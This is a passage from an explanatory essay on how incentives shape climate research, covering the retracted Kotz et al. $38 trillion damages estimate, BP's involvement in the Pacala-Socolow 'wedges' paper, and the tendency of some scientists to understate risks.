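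Brown also reviewed the 50 most prominent climate papers that *Nature* and *Science* had published in five years. He judged that almost three-quarters encouraged faster cuts in emissions, that more than half struck a pessimistic or warning tone, and that none dealt mainly with the risks of strict energy policy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Brown classified the papers himself and chose them from a ranking based largely on citations. The list therefore reflects what other scientists chose to cite as well as what editors chose to print. Warming also does real harm, so an unbiased literature would be pessimistic too.

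Brown's individual examples are easier to check. One team estimated how many heat deaths were due to climate change and used the result to call for more ambitious policies, but did not count the cold deaths that warming prevents. Another found that in the newest crop models, warming and extra carbon dioxide would raise wheat and rice yields and lower maize yields, but ended its abstract by describing growing risks to the main farming regions. Neither example shows that anyone reported a false number. Brown's complaint about his own treatment is less persuasive. In 2018 *Nature* rejected, without review, his paper arguing that the Paris climate targets would do net economic harm up to 2100, but the journal rejects about 92% of submissions.

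Was Brown dishonest? He did not claim that warming was the only cause of the fires, and the paper's title made clear that it was about warming. But he chose the question partly to appeal to an audience and did not say so until the paper was published, much like the referee who lists true faults for a hidden reason. He proposed that journals accept or reject a study based on its question and method, before anyone knows the result, which would remove the temptation.

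### The $38 trillion estimate

Brown also describes a selection effect that doesn't depend on how anyone frames the results. Research on the harm from climate change often uses new methods that give different answers, and the teams whose methods happen to give a compelling answer get into *Nature* or *Science*. The best-known recent error in the field could have been published this way.

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, estimated in *Nature* that climate change would reduce average income by 19% within 26 years and cost the world $38 trillion a year by 2049. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used their work in the scenarios it provides for testing how banks would cope with climate change. Readers opened the paper over 300,000 times,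 according to Retraction Watch (2025).

In an August 2025 critique, the economists Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang noted that the paper's projected 62% loss of global output by 2100 was roughly three times what similar studies had found. They traced the difference to anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. When they removed that country, the estimate fell to about the level of the earlier studies. A few extreme papers had a similar effect on the estimates of what bond purchases achieved.

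Christof Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at the Potsdam Institute itself, published a second critique a week later. He argued that the paper treated regional economies as more independent than they are. Twenty regions of one country that go through the same recession provide closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. After correcting for this, he found the results were no longer statistically significant.

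Kotz, Levermann and Wenz broadly accepted the criticisms and revised their analysis. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) records that they took full responsibility and thanked all four critics by name. They now estimate a 17% loss of income after 26 years, down from 19%, with a wider range of uncertainty. Schötz says the revised analysis still ignores strong links between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors answer that the links they measured weakened with distance.

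The near-term figure hardly moved, while the critics' estimate for 2100 was about two-thirds lower. Kotz and his colleagues changed their method as well as their data, and the changes brought their result back close to the original. That isn't evidence of bad faith, but it is a good reason to wait for reviewers who have no stake in the first answer.

Nothing suggests that the authors knew about the faulty data, but rewards may still have helped the mistake along. A fault in one country's accounts could just as well have made the damage look small. The estimate would then have been unremarkable, *Nature* might well have declined it, and few reporters would have written about it. Errors in famous papers can therefore lean towards alarm even if errors in general do not. An ordinary slip that reviewers missed explains this one paper equally well, and telling the two explanations apart would require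 a collection of corrected papers, sorted by the direction of the mistake.

The correction is a point in the field's favour, because it came from other specialists, sixteen months after publication. Hsiang had co-written a 2015 paper in *Nature* that projected a loss of about 23% of average income by 2100, so he was not denying that climate change is costly. He also stood to gain from showing that a rival figure was too high, which is the kind of self-interest that defenders of credit-seeking rely on.

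### BP and the "wedges"

Rewards can also favour reassuring research. In 2004 Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow of Princeton University published a paper in *Science* proposing to limit emissions through equal "wedges", each of which would, after fifty years, cut emissions by a billion tonnes of carbon a year. They listed 15 candidates, including wind power, nuclear power and more efficient cars, and said the world could begin with existing technology. Eight of the 15 still used fossil fuels, and three relied on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. Al Gore used the idea in his film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and other researchers have cited the paper more than 3,000 times.

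The paper came out of the Carbon Mitigation Initiative, the Princeton programme that BP funded for 25 years. In June 2026 the news organisations ProPublica and Drilled published an investigation of BP's close involvement, based partly on archived emails. BP's chief executive, John Browne, supplied the word "wedges". His climate adviser, Chris Mottershead, asked for a punchier style, checked the calculations and wrote his own version of a late draft. Pacala and Socolow refused to add his statements that climate science was "provisional" and that "great uncertainties remain", but they kept some of his other edits, such as moving a strong line to the top.

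Both men say that BP had no control over the scientific content, and Pacala says they would have made the surviving changes anyway. He rejects the idea of a subtler influence and told the reporters that people who are subconsciously swayed have "weak character". Much research on industry funding suggests otherwise. But character may not matter here, because BP chose the men for views they already held. In 2000 it invited proposals from Princeton, Stanford and MIT, after one of its staff heard Socolow speak about carbon capture. Socolow had argued since at least 1997 that the world could keep using fossil fuels if it buried the emissions. The drug companies did much the same when they funded cardiologists who already preferred the quick method.

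The selection continued once the programme was running. Socolow agreed that BP's money probably depended on his support for keeping fossil fuels in use, and he says the paper would probably not exist without that money. A renewal document for 2016 to 2020 described the programme's job as inventing a future in which the fossil fuel industries "have not disappeared". BP eventually gave more than $56 million.

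None of this requires dishonesty, but the reporters raise a separate question about disclosure. A footnote in the paper named BP and Ford as sponsors, identified Mottershead as a BP employee and thanked him along with several scientists, but gave no hint that he had rewritten a draft. Pacala had offered Mottershead co-authorship, which he declined, and at one point put his name at the top of the paper. Pacala would have been unlikely to do either if he had wanted to hide Mottershead's role. *Science* requires authors to list anyone who contributes substantially, and Pacala says that Mottershead affected only the style. The disclosure was inadequate, but on this evidence it looks more like carelessness than an attempt to deceive.

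Pacala and Socolow's claim in the paper that every wedge was "already deployed at an industrial scale" is harder to defend. Companies were using each part of carbon capture, but hardly anyone had combined the parts to capture a power station's emissions. Pacala now calls the wording a "communications compromise". He may have been sure that the parts would work together, but he knew that using them separately was different from using the complete system, and most readers did not. The statement was misleading on the point that mattered most to the sponsor. It was dishonest only if he meant readers to miss the difference.

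Before publication, Bob Williams, whose work on carbon capture had inspired Socolow's, warned that a draft made the problem sound easier than it was. Ken Caldeira, Marty Hoffert and others made the same complaint in a 2013 critique. The full extent of BP's role took 22 years to come out because the evidence was in letters rather than in data that critics could analyse. *Carbon Captured*, the ProPublica series that includes the investigation, makes the broader claim that research funded by oil companies delayed cuts in emissions by decades. That is much harder to establish, since governments had many other reasons to delay.

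### Scientists who understate

Some scientists may play down bad news even when no sponsor encourages them to. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues called this "erring on the side of least drama" in *Climate change prediction* (2013). Scientists value restraint and expect critics to call them alarmist, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one. Their reward is the good opinion of colleagues, which is also said to make scientists exaggerate.

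Rewards may have shaped projections of sea level rise. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 21 to 48 centimetres by the 2090s in a mid-range scenario, leaving out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea. In 2021 it projected 44 to 76 centimetres by 2100, also in a mid-range scenario, partly because the assessors could by then say more about the ice. Ordinary caution could also explain the 2007 omission, since nobody could model the acceleration reliably at the time and the IPCC stated openly what it had left out. Still, many readers took the 2007 range at face value, and the omission could only make it too low.

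The case that scientists generally understate the problem is weaker. About as many early forecasts of global temperature were too warm as too cool. Oreskes has also campaigned against oil companies, so the theory that things are worse than scientists admit suits her as much as the opposite theory suits Pielke. However, Hausfather and colleagues report that the IPCC now sees greater risks at any given level of warming than it did before. If the newer assessment is right, studies that used RCP8.5 may have assumed too much warming but too little harm per degree, and the two errors would partly cancel.

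An incentive explanation that can account for both exaggeration and understatement risks explaining any result. It becomes testable if the direction of the error depends on the setting. Researchers competing for space in a famous journal gain from striking results, while scientists writing an assessment gain from caution because they have to agree with one another and get the summary past government delegates. If so, prominent papers should tend to report larger effects than the assessments, and later evidence should fall somewhere between them. Kotz's estimate for 2100 and the 2007 range for sea level fit this pattern, but two hand-picked examples can't establish it.

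### Whether any of this touches the cause of the warming

These disputes are about how much people will emit, what the damage will cost, how easily the world could cut emissions and how much ice will melt. The answers lie decades ahead or depend on contested economics, so a slanted estimate can go uncorrected for a long time. The speed of correction also depended on whether critics had the relevant information and a reason to check it. People with a rival estimate could get Kotz's data, and the error lasted little more than a year. The assumptions in RCP8.5 were public from 2011, but few climate scientists had any reason to study coal reserves.

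The evidence that humans are the main cause of the warming so far depends on past emissions and measured temperatures. The forecasts that best support this conclusion were made before 2002, when RCP8.5 did not yet exist. Removing the Uzbek data changes the estimated economic cost of a degree of warming but not the measured temperatures. Pielke and Ritchie, who call the misuse of the scenarios one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity, say in the same article that human-caused climate change is real and poses significant risks.

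Hausfather notes that the clear signal from a high scenario is also useful in attribution studies. If the scenario is unrealistic, a critic might reasonably ask whether the attribution is too. Researchers can learn from an exaggerated simulation what pattern to look for, such as a warming lower atmosphere under a cooling stratosphere, but they still have to find that pattern in the observations, at whatever strength it has there. RCP8.5 also had emissions about right up to the early 2010s, and nearly all its errors are in its projections of the future.
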